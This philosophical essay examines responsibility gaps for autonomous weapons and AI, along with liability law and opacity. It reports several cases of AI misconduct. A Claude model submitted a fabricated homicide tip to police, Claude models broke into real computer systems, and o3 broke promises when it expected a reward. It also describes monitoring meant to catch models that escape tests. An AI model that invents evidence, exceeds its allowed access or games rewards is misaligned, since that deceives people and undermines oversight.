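People use orthogonality and instrumental convergence to argue that AI could do enormous harm. The argument from responsibility gaps is instead that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the death. This argument would apply even if the weapon killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

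### Machines that go on learning

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with how we normally assign responsibility for machines. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the ordinary way, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles aren't supposed to explode. An operating manual transfers control to the operator in the sense that it describes what the machine will do, so the operator can decide whether to use it.

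Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
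3. So for some of what it does, neither of them has enough control.
4. So we can't fairly hold either of them responsible for those things.

Most of Matthias's examples are undramatic. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Matthias doesn't want to ban such machines, and thinks it's unrealistic to expect society to give them up.

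Another of Matthias's examples makes the gap look less worrying. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay, when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to judge the ground from pictures, and it also falls into a hole. If we can accept having nobody to blame for the loss of the first vehicle, we need a reason to think it is worse to have nobody to blame for the loss of the second. The four steps don't provide one, because they don't show that anyone *ought* to answer for the loss.

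Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3. Someone who fires a gun blindfolded into a crowd and kills someone can't predict whom the bullet will hit, but is responsible for the death because firing was reckless. Matthias partly admits this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

### Sparrow's robot war criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose a case in which somebody clearly ought to answer. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, we would call it a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

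1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't answer for them, because they may have given fair warning of the weapon's limits, and they couldn't predict what it would learn.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence an autonomous weapon but don't determine what it does.
4. The weapon can't, because we can't punish it.
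5. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow bases step 1 mainly on respect. If nobody takes responsibility for killing our enemies, he says, we treat them like vermin. He adds that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that the laws of war would be useless with nobody to prosecute. The word "typically" allows for accidents, which happen in every war.

To support step 2, he compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. To support step 4, he argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could destroy a robot or stop its wages, but this would be punishment only if we would owe the robot something for its suffering if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose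 of building it.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. Sparrow agrees that a commander who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the commander accepted that risk. He says the same of weapons such as cruise missiles. But he thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair once weapons really choose their own targets, since nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does.

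That principle doesn't hold for people. If you hire an assassin, you are responsible for the murder, even though the assassin freely chose to commit it. Sparrow could reply that you wanted the victim dead, whereas the commander didn't want anyone to bomb prisoners. But then the commander's excuse is having had no reason to expect the bombing, and the weapon's autonomy doesn't guarantee that.

Sparrow thinks that making a human approve every attack would avoid the problem only for a while. Battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and an army that lets its weapons fire without approval will have an advantage over one that doesn't. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI to tell friend from foe.

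### Soldiers, children, dogs and shells

We can now run Sparrow's argument on other things that armies and police forces use.

| What someone sends out | Can it deserve blame? | Does the argument condemn it? | Do most people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult soldiers | Usually | No | Yes |
| Child soldiers | Hardly | Yes, if their commanders can't answer for them | No |
| Police dogs | No | Only if step 1 also covers injuries outside war | Yes, with rules |
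| Artillery | No | No, because the commander accepted the risk | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines | No | Yes, according to Sparrow | No, most governments have banned them |

A commander can't predict everything that adult soldiers will do, so step 3 is about as true of them as of a robot. The argument still doesn't show that using them is wrong, because step 4 fails when a soldier who murders prisoners deserves punishment. But armies don't always punish such soldiers. After American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, courts convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three years under house arrest. Sparrow requires only that someone *can* justly be held responsible for a death, which may be little comfort to a family if nobody ever is.

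Soldiers also make honest mistakes. If one of them shoots a farmer at night after taking every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame. A strict rule that someone must be blameworthy for every wrongful death would condemn human armies too.

Sparrow himself compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who he thinks fall between tools and responsible adults. They make real choices, so their commander doesn't fully control them, but they can't fully understand what they are doing. Nearly everyone condemns the use of child soldiers, so Sparrow's argument doesn't prove too much by condemning it as well. But the harm to the children is already a sufficient reason to condemn it.

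In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Kony's aim was to terrorize, which makes the case easy, so Simpson and Müller add a milder one. If you let a learner driver take your car out alone and they crash, you are responsible, even if they were nearly competent.

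They do accept that there are responsibility gaps elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England. If their parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out. A commander who releases a weapon is more like Kony or the owner of the car than like those parents, so the comparison with child soldiers counts against step 3.

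Trained animals are closer to robots in one respect, because we can't hold them responsible at all. The Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks in the Second World War, and some of them ran back to the Soviet trenches instead. The dogs weren't to blame, and perhaps nobody was the first time. But after that, any officer who released more dogs near his own men knew the danger. Using police dogs is more acceptable, but they rarely kill anyone, so the practice hardly counts against a claim about killing in war. It does count against the broader claim that nobody should use an unpredictable creature that can hurt people.

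That leaves machines that fail by chance. A shell with an invisible defect may fall on a school even though the manufacturer, the gunner and the commander did their jobs properly. Nobody chose that result or could have predicted it, yet we don't conclude that armies must give up artillery.

### How reliable does a weapon have to be?

Simpson and Müller use ordinary engineering to explain why. Nobody can make a bridge perfectly safe, and beyond some point the money would do more good elsewhere. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a thing ought to be. A bridge might have to last a hundred years, carry vehicles of up to five tons and survive a moderate earthquake. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses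 in the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible.

Sometimes we can't tell from one failure whether a product is good enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine is acceptable only if it makes at most 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, we can't tell whether the drug meets that standard until we find out what happened to everyone else who took it. Simpson and Müller think the company that sells the drug is still responsible for Andy's hallucinations, because it knew they were possible, but is not necessarily to blame for them.

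A single bad strike likewise doesn't show that an autonomous weapon was too unreliable to use. Simpson and Müller judge a weapon by whether its use distributes risk fairly, and they think some autonomous weapons will meet that standard. They also say that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and build these weapons.

Patients take mefloquine for their own benefit, whereas villagers gain nothing from an enemy drone, and Simpson and Müller agree that it matters who bears a risk. But villagers gain nothing from enemy shells either, so an objection based on this difference would apply to artillery as well as to autonomous weapons.

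### Is there really a gap?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He thinks being in command can make people responsible for what happens under them. An officer who could have kept the weapon in its hangar had some control over whether it killed anyone.

This kind of control can't be enough for blame, though, or Himmelreich's reply would prove too much as well. An officer can also keep soldiers in barracks, but we don't blame officers for every crime a soldier commits on patrol. We blame them if they knew or should have known what the soldier was likely to do. Himmelreich's reply therefore works for weapons whose failures someone could have foreseen.

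A responsibility gap requires that someone ought to answer for a harm and that nobody fairly can. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that it is difficult for a harm to meet both conditions at once. If someone was careless, we can blame them, and if nobody was, the harm may have been an accident, in which case we have no reason to look for a culprit. They conclude that our everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate for the new machines. Sparrow's example of the bombed prisoners is a hard case for this view, because it seems wrong to call a deliberate massacre an accident.

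Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that holding someone responsible includes asking for reasons, demanding changes and insisting on compensation, as well as punishing. An army can do the first three after a robot kills civilians, but it may have nobody to punish. This answers the worry that nobody will explain or correct what happened, but not the worry that a killer has escaped justice.

Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would matter even if there was one, and he doubts that it would break the rules of just war. To illustrate his question with invented numbers, suppose human pilots hit the wrong vehicle in 10 of 1,000 attacks, and the pilot was careless in 3 of those cases. Autonomous drones hit the wrong vehicle in only 2 of 1,000 attacks, and nobody is to blame either time.

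| | Wrong vehicles hit | Somebody is to blame | Nobody is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilots | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Autonomous drones | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Nobody is ever to blame for the drones' errors, so step 1 implies that we should use the pilots. Yet the pilots kill more people overall and cause more deaths for which nobody is to blame. Someone who lives under the flight path would surely choose the drones.

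Sparrow could answer that sending a machine shows contempt even if it seldom errs, because respect doesn't depend on the number of deaths. He later developed this into a separate argument. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. It is hard to see how a missile from a distant ship shows more respect for the people it kills than a drone does.

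John Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses may suffer for it for years. If a doctor had two dying patients and one ventilator, a machine that chose by a fair rule would spare the doctor the guilt. This is a humane argument for hospitals, but it applies poorly to war, where there is good reason to keep it hard to order a killing. A general who found it easier might order more killings.

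Some philosophers have suggested closing the gap by having a senior officer promise in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. This removes Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer, who has volunteered. It also gives the officer a good reason to check the weapon carefully. But if the officer took every reasonable care and the weapon still killed prisoners, the victims' families could hold the officer responsible even though no one had done wrong.

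### From blame to control

A defender of Sparrow's argument needs a premise that is true of autonomous weapons and false of soldiers, artillery and police dogs. The best candidate is that the weapon makes the kind of choices we would normally blame someone for, that it can't deserve blame itself, and that no human has enough control over it to deserve the blame instead.

The premise excludes soldiers because they can deserve blame, shells because they don't make choices, and dogs because they don't decide that prisoners are too burdensome to guard. It does this without excluding child soldiers or landmines by fiat, and it is clearly relevant to whether anyone can answer for a death.

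The argument's last part is the weak one, because how much control people have depends on their own choices rather than on AI itself. They choose where to send a weapon, for how long, after what tests and with what means of stopping it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) says that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. If that is right, the responsibility gap is a reason to insist on control and to forbid uses that make it impossible, but not to forbid an autonomous weapon that people do control.

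Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are nobody's fault and we can blame the rest on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let a bad machine into use. They worry instead about *control gaps*. They think a machine that acts for itself should control its behaviour about as well as a responsible person would, so that the risk it imposes is morally acceptable. A machine that falls short of this standard has a control gap, and they expect that some machines will.

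Their version passes the overgeneralization test easily. When applied to artillery or dogs, it rules out only those that are too dangerous, as it should. But it no longer supports Sparrow's conclusion, since an autonomous weapon that was safe enough would be acceptable even if it sometimes killed people and nobody was to blame.

### A strike on a farm lorry

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy rocket launchers within a five-kilometre square over two hours. The drone fires at a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills four farm workers. Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on details that saying "the AI did it" leaves out.

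If tests had shown that the drone mistakes pipes for rockets one time in twenty, and the commander sent it over farmland anyway, the commander is responsible. If the manufacturer had hidden those tests, the people who hid them are responsible. In either case, someone had enough control to prevent the deaths. How to hold a whole organisation responsible, and who should pay, are further questions.

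Suppose the tests were honest and thorough, the drone made this mistake once in 5,000 times, and the commander had good evidence that the farmers had left. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame. The drone mistook the pipes for rockets, but a careful pilot might have done the same, and we wouldn't blame the pilot. The case is sad, but it is the same kind of case as the shell with the invisible defect.

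The added premise is true only if we change the story again. This time the drone correctly identifies the farm workers and kills them anyway, because it has learned that launchers are easier to find when everyone else is afraid to drive. Nothing in its tests had given anyone a reason to expect this. A pilot who did the same would be a murderer, but we can't punish the drone. Here there does seem to be a killing that somebody ought to answer for and nobody can.

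The drone's makers could hardly say they had no warning, however. The experiments on o3 showed that a model can learn to break a promise when it expects a reward for finishing its task, so anyone who trains a weapon by rewarding results has reason to check for this. After one such attack, everybody knows of the danger, so an army that flies the same drone the next morning is like the officer who releases another dog.

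A real gap is therefore likely to be rare and brief, unless an army goes on using a weapon that keeps surprising it in new ways, in which case we can blame the people who decided to go on using it. Sparrow's step 1 rules out a weapon only if *typically* nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes, and it is hard to imagine such a weapon whose users aren't reckless.

### The Geneva decision

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Some want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, since the laws of war bind states and people but not machines. ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States are among the governments that think existing law is enough.

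In September 2026 a group of government experts settled on the elements of a possible agreement, and in November a conference of the member states in Geneva endorsed them. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the elements state that responsibility for using an autonomous weapon cannot pass to a machine. States should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit their targets, area and time of operation. People should also be able to stop them where feasible.

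Sparrow would agree that the machine can't be responsible, but he denies that we can always find a human who can fairly be held responsible. Declaring an officer responsible doesn't solve this, because if the officer had no control over what the weapon did, the declaration would only create the injustice Sparrow warned about. The practical measures matter more, because limits on time, place and targets would give the officer enough control to make the blame fair.

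Such control may be hard to locate. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the experts' description covers loose networks as well as single machines. One sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and a third device may fire. The next attack may use a different sensor, program and device. An officer in charge of one part might know very little about the others.

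The elements aren't binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference gave the experts until 2028 to work out a possible accord and left open whether it would be binding. Governments also disagree about what they have already accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

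The Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the proposal had wide support but was not included in the experts' final text. Yet Sparrow's argument is most convincing for these weapons, because a commander who limits where and when they operate may still not know whom they will kill.

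## Responsibility gaps: organisations and liability law

An army that flies drones consists of thousands of people, most of whom control only a small part of what the army does. The same is true of firms and ministries. If we shouldn't use a weapon because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, perhaps we shouldn't rely on large organisations either.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, which is that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He wanted to ask what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blame whoever was at the top or blame everyone equally.

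In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed someone had closed them. Managers on shore had dismissed requests for a warning light. A public inquiry blamed people at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because English law then required them to show that a senior manager was personally guilty of it.

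Several people had been careless, so this wasn't a responsibility gap in the strict sense. In 2011, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees wrote about a purer case, the responsibility void, in which no member of a committee is responsible for the committee's decision.

A simple vote doesn't usually create a responsibility void. Suppose five directors vote unanimously to dump poison in a river. Any three votes were enough to pass the motion, so each director can say it would have passed without them. But each vote was a necessary part of some group of three, so on the test of causation that Braham and van Hees use, every vote helped to cause the dumping. Each director could also have avoided taking part by voting no, so all five are responsible.

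### Three people and a heater

A void is more likely when people vote on a conclusion for different reasons. Suppose a company should recall a heater only if the heater can overheat, overheating can start a fire, and a recall would reach most owners. Three managers vote on whether to recall it:

| | Can it overheat? | Could that start a fire? | Would a recall reach most owners? | Recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
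| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bill | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clare | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

All three managers vote against a recall, although a majority accepts each of the three reasons for one. A heater then burns down a house. If each manager had decent evidence for their one mistaken belief, perhaps none of them deserves blame. Yet the committee would have recalled the heater if it had voted on each reason separately and followed the results.

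A sceptic could answer that each manager should have been less confident after hearing two colleagues disagree, or that whoever chose the voting procedure should have foreseen the problem. This is plausible for three people sitting around a table, but less plausible for a ministry where one department knows about the overheating, another knows about the fires, and neither knows what the other has found.

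### Should we close the ministries?

We can now run the argument against autonomous weapons on organisations:

1. It is wrong to rely on something for life-and-death decisions if there is typically nobody who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. In a large organisation, each member may know and control too little to answer for a death.
3. The organisation can't answer for it, because we can't make an organisation suffer.
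4. So it is wrong to rely on large organisations for life-and-death decisions.

We would also have to condemn hospitals, airlines and health ministries by the same argument. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a defender of the case against AI has to show why the argument fails for these organisations but not for AI.

The easiest reply is that step 2 is only about what *may* happen. When an organisation kills someone, an inquiry can usually find people who were careless, as in the ferry case, so the responsibility gap isn't typical. But the same reply seemed to work for autonomous weapons. The defender can instead reject step 3 and say that an organisation can itself deserve blame.

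### Blaming a company

The philosopher Philip Pettit defended this view in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

- It faces a choice between options that differ morally.
- It can understand the considerations that make one option better than another.
- It has enough control to act on that understanding.

The heater company can meet all three conditions. It has to choose whether to leave a dangerous product in people's homes, its managers can put the danger on the agenda, and it can act on what they decide. The company's judgment needn't match any individual manager's. If it had decided by having its three managers vote on each reason separately, it would have chosen a recall that none of them favoured.

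Pettit also gives a practical reason for blaming companies. If we could blame only individuals, people could arrange their business so that it did harm while each of them had an excuse. He adds that treating a group as responsible can help it become responsible, as parents sometimes encourage responsibility in a teenager by trusting them slightly more than they have earned.

The usual objection is that a company has no body to punish. A fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing, or on customers through higher prices. Sparrow said that we can't punish a robot because it can't suffer. A company, as distinct from its members, can't suffer either. Anyone who follows Pettit must therefore think that we can appropriately blame something that can't suffer, perhaps because in blaming it we demand that it admit wrongdoing and change its conduct.

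Christian List, who had developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, extended the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that organisations are non-human agents that we already live with. If they can be responsible by meeting Pettit's conditions, an AI that meets them could in principle be responsible too.

This is a problem for anyone defending Sparrow. If responsibility requires the ability to suffer, neither companies nor today's robots can be responsible, yet we accept companies. If it doesn't, a sufficiently capable AI might be responsible for what it does, and there would be no responsibility gap. A defender could still say that current AI fails Pettit's third condition, because a system like o3 may be honest only when it expects honesty to earn a reward. But we would blame a company that was honest only when it expected an inspection.

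### Assets, members and procedures

A better way to distinguish an AI from a company is by what we can do after blaming it. A company has money, so its victims can sue it. It has members, so a court can send a guilty manager to prison. It can also reform its own procedures. An AI model normally has no property or members, and its developers do the reforming when they retrain it.

If people blamed only the model, its owner might face few consequences. The company that runs an AI meets all the conditions for responsibility that the AI doesn't, so it usually makes more sense to hold the company responsible.

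The law could give an AI agent some assets of its own, as in the proposal for AI corporations that *How to Count AIs* describes. But the agent's owner could leave it with too little money to compensate people it harms. A New York case from 1966 illustrates the problem. William Carlton had divided a fleet of taxis among ten corporations, each of which owned only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky, and the state's highest court held that his complaint, as written, didn't justify making Carlton pay personally. Giving an AI its own corporation with no money would make it even easier for its owner to avoid paying.

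### Who pays when nobody is to blame?

Courts often have to decide who pays for a harm without deciding who deserves blame. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. In 2016 the British Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for an attack on a customer by one of its petrol station attendants, although no manager had done anything wrong. But in 2020 the same court decided that Morrisons didn't have to pay when an employee with a grudge leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues.

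The rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit doesn't transfer easily to AI, because an AI can't legally commit a wrong. The victim therefore has to show that the company itself was careless, or rely on another rule.

The law can hold an animal's keeper liable for harm even when nobody did anything wrong. In England, the keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the damage it does, however good the cage was. The keeper of a dog is usually liable without fault only if they knew what made that dog dangerous. A legislature could treat AI systems the same way, applying the stricter rule to the most dangerous ones.

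Makers of defective products are also liable even when they are not at fault. European countries have had this rule since the 1980s, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles this by covering software, including AI. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive also covers the learning machines that worried Matthias. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The court must presume a defect if the victim shows that there probably was one but the technology is so complicated that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer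 can try to rebut the presumption.

A manufacturer can still usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury (including recognized psychological injury) and damage to private property or data. Someone who loses a job because an AI system wrongly flags them for theft would have to claim under another law.

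The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped, because it would have made it easier to sue a company whose carelessness had led an AI to cause harm. It would have let courts order the company to disclose evidence and sometimes presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

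Britain has decided in advance who will answer for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answerable to a regulator instead. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorization, and withholding safety information from it can be a crime. The government aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

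Suppose one of these cars kills a child in a situation that nobody could have anticipated. Under these laws, the insurer will pay the parents, the regulator can insist on changes to the software, and the parents can often get an explanation. But the laws can't make someone guilty, and there may be nobody for the parents to blame.

### A false murder tip

A small case shows how responsibility can work in practice. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about old killings, and the model filled in the tip form.

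Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, and the model had seen nobody. The model left the spaces for a name and contact details empty.

Nobody seems to have been hurt. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip among the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) said that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

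Anthropic could have foreseen something like this. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Whoever wrote those instructions knew that the model would act on real websites and might do harm there. But the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms.

It would also have been easy to prevent. Whoever wrote the instructions could have added one more prohibition, or Anthropic could have let the model practise on saved copies of web pages.

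Suppose Anthropic had hired a student to do the same job with the same instructions. Nobody would have thought to tell the student not to invent evidence about a murder, and a student who invented it would deserve most of the blame. People who write instructions for employees rely on what any decent adult already knows. They can rely on this less when they write instructions for an AI, so more of the responsibility falls on them.

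The student might also have committed a crime. Pennsylvania law forbids pretending to give the police information about an offence when you know you have none. A court can't convict a model, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so the offence seems to apply to nobody. This gap in the criminal law isn't a gap in responsibility, because people can be responsible for failing to prevent something they didn't know was happening.

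Anthropic did answer for the tip, but slowly. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that, according to the police, Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

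Anthropic then met the police, published its account, began changing its training, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A model couldn't do these things for itself, and they are roughly what Pettit would want from a responsible organisation. But Anthropic was investigating itself. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and said it underlined the need for independent verification.

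The public accounts don't identify who wrote the instructions, who approved the use of live websites, or who was supposed to be watching. As on the ferry, there may be no single culprit. This problem of many hands in a company would have arisen in much the same way if the company had sent out a hundred badly supervised students.

If the tip had named a neighbour and the police had arrested him, he might have lost his job and struggled to get compensation. Even Europe's new product liability rules wouldn't cover his lost wages unless he had also suffered an injury or another harm they list. So the law may leave a victim without compensation even when it is fairly clear which company was at fault.

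### Can the law keep up?

A defender of the responsibility-gap argument could condemn AI without condemning companies by adding that AI spreads control over decisions faster than institutions can reassign liability for them. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI booking agent that a start-up built on another company's model, with a payment tool from a fourth company. The agent cancels a patient's flight to a hospital. Each company can blame the other three, and it may be that none of them saw what the agent was doing.

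The number of actions makes this worse. After earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' actions. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A person reading one a minute without sleeping would have needed more than 17 years. The search found no further cases as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the false tip.

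According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has also built a program that stops a model when it tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets access to the internet. This is a real reform, but such a program would probably have missed the tip, because the model was supposed to be on the internet and didn't have to break into anything.

The law has been slow. Britain's law commissions began reviewing the rules for self-driving cars in 2018, and the new system is due to start in 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time it abandoned the proposal, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots.

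But spreading control doesn't always make liability hard to assign. Under the European directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and let them settle their shares among themselves. Britain also passed its law on self-driving cars before many were on its roads. The added premise is therefore more plausible for general-purpose agents than for cars, and for financial losses than for injuries.

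Factories also once had responsibility gaps. In 1837 an English court rejected a claim by Charles Priestley, a butcher's servant who sued his employer after an overloaded van collapsed and broke his leg. Later judges developed the decision into a rule that workers generally couldn't sue an employer for a fellow worker's carelessness. Because factories and railways were dividing work among more and more people, the rule left many injured workers without compensation. In 1897 Parliament made employers in some dangerous trades compensate injured workers regardless of fault, but it didn't abolish the old rule until 1948.

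Those sixty years show that Parliament should have acted sooner, not that nobody should have built factories. Likewise, the added premise gives governments a good reason to make companies carry insurance before they let AI agents handle other people's money or medical appointments. It is less useful to someone who agrees with Sparrow, because his objection was not that the victims' families would go unpaid.

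## Opacity: AI compared with medicines of unknown mechanism

Even if an insurer promised to pay for every mistake that a hospital's diagnostic AI might make, you might not want to stake your life on a system that nobody can explain. The objection runs like this:

1. In high-stakes matters, we should not rely on something if nobody can explain how it produces its results.
2. Nobody can explain how many of the most capable AI systems produce their results.
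3. So we should not rely on those systems in high-stakes matters.

By the same reasoning, doctors should stop prescribing some medicines that have helped millions of people.

### Kinds of opacity

Some systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. A company may refuse to publish the formula behind a risk score because competitors would copy it. Making the company publish the formula would solve this problem, and the same goes for a tonic with a secret recipe.

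Neural networks are opaque mainly because they are complex. An engineer can read every parameter and repeat every calculation and still not know why the network classifies one mole as cancerous and another as harmless.

Lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder, is one of the simplest substances in medicine. It is still opaque, because nobody understands the brain well enough to say why lithium steadies people's moods.

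Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) discusses Jenna Burrell's list of kinds of opacity, which also includes technical illiteracy. Most of us can't read computer code, but experts can, so this kind of opacity doesn't support step 2.

The distinction between complexity and missing knowledge slightly favours AI. Researchers can run a neural network on the same case as often as they like, change one number inside it and see what happens, which they can't do with a patient's brain.

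### Lithium and paracetamol

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had suspected that a toxin in the body caused mania, and had injected guinea pigs with a lithium compound mostly because it dissolved well. The guinea pigs became sluggish, but this may have been only because lithium was poisoning them, and his theory was wrong. Later trials still showed that the drug works. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium affects, but they haven't established which of these effects matters. Lithium's American label still lists its mechanism as unknown.

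Researchers know more about paracetamol, a common painkiller since the 1950s. The body turns some of it into a substance that acts on nerve cells, but researchers still disagree about how much of the pain relief this explains. Trials have shown that paracetamol helps with some kinds of pain and does little for others, such as ordinary back pain.

American law requires a company to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works. The label must summarize what is known about the drug's mechanism or state that the mechanism is unknown. So regulators will approve a drug even if nobody knows how it works.

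Explanations are still useful. A large overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver, and in the 1970s researchers worked out that it uses up a substance that protects liver cells. Doctors could then give patients a drug that replaces it. Lithium is also dangerous, and one of Cade's first patients died of lithium poisoning. Doctors now prevent this with regular blood tests, which show when a dose is too high even though nobody knows why the right dose works.

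### Accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London compared AI with medicines in 2019. He says we expect engineers to explain why a bridge will stand, because they understand the forces on it very well. But doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism.

London adds that patients have suffered because doctors trusted explanations too much. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

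Preferring a less accurate system because it is simpler is therefore, in London's words, a "lethal prejudice", unless patients gain something else that makes up for the lost accuracy. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a transparent one finds 90, with equally many false alarms. A hospital that insists on the transparent system misses five more of every 100 tumours so that its doctors can follow the reasoning.

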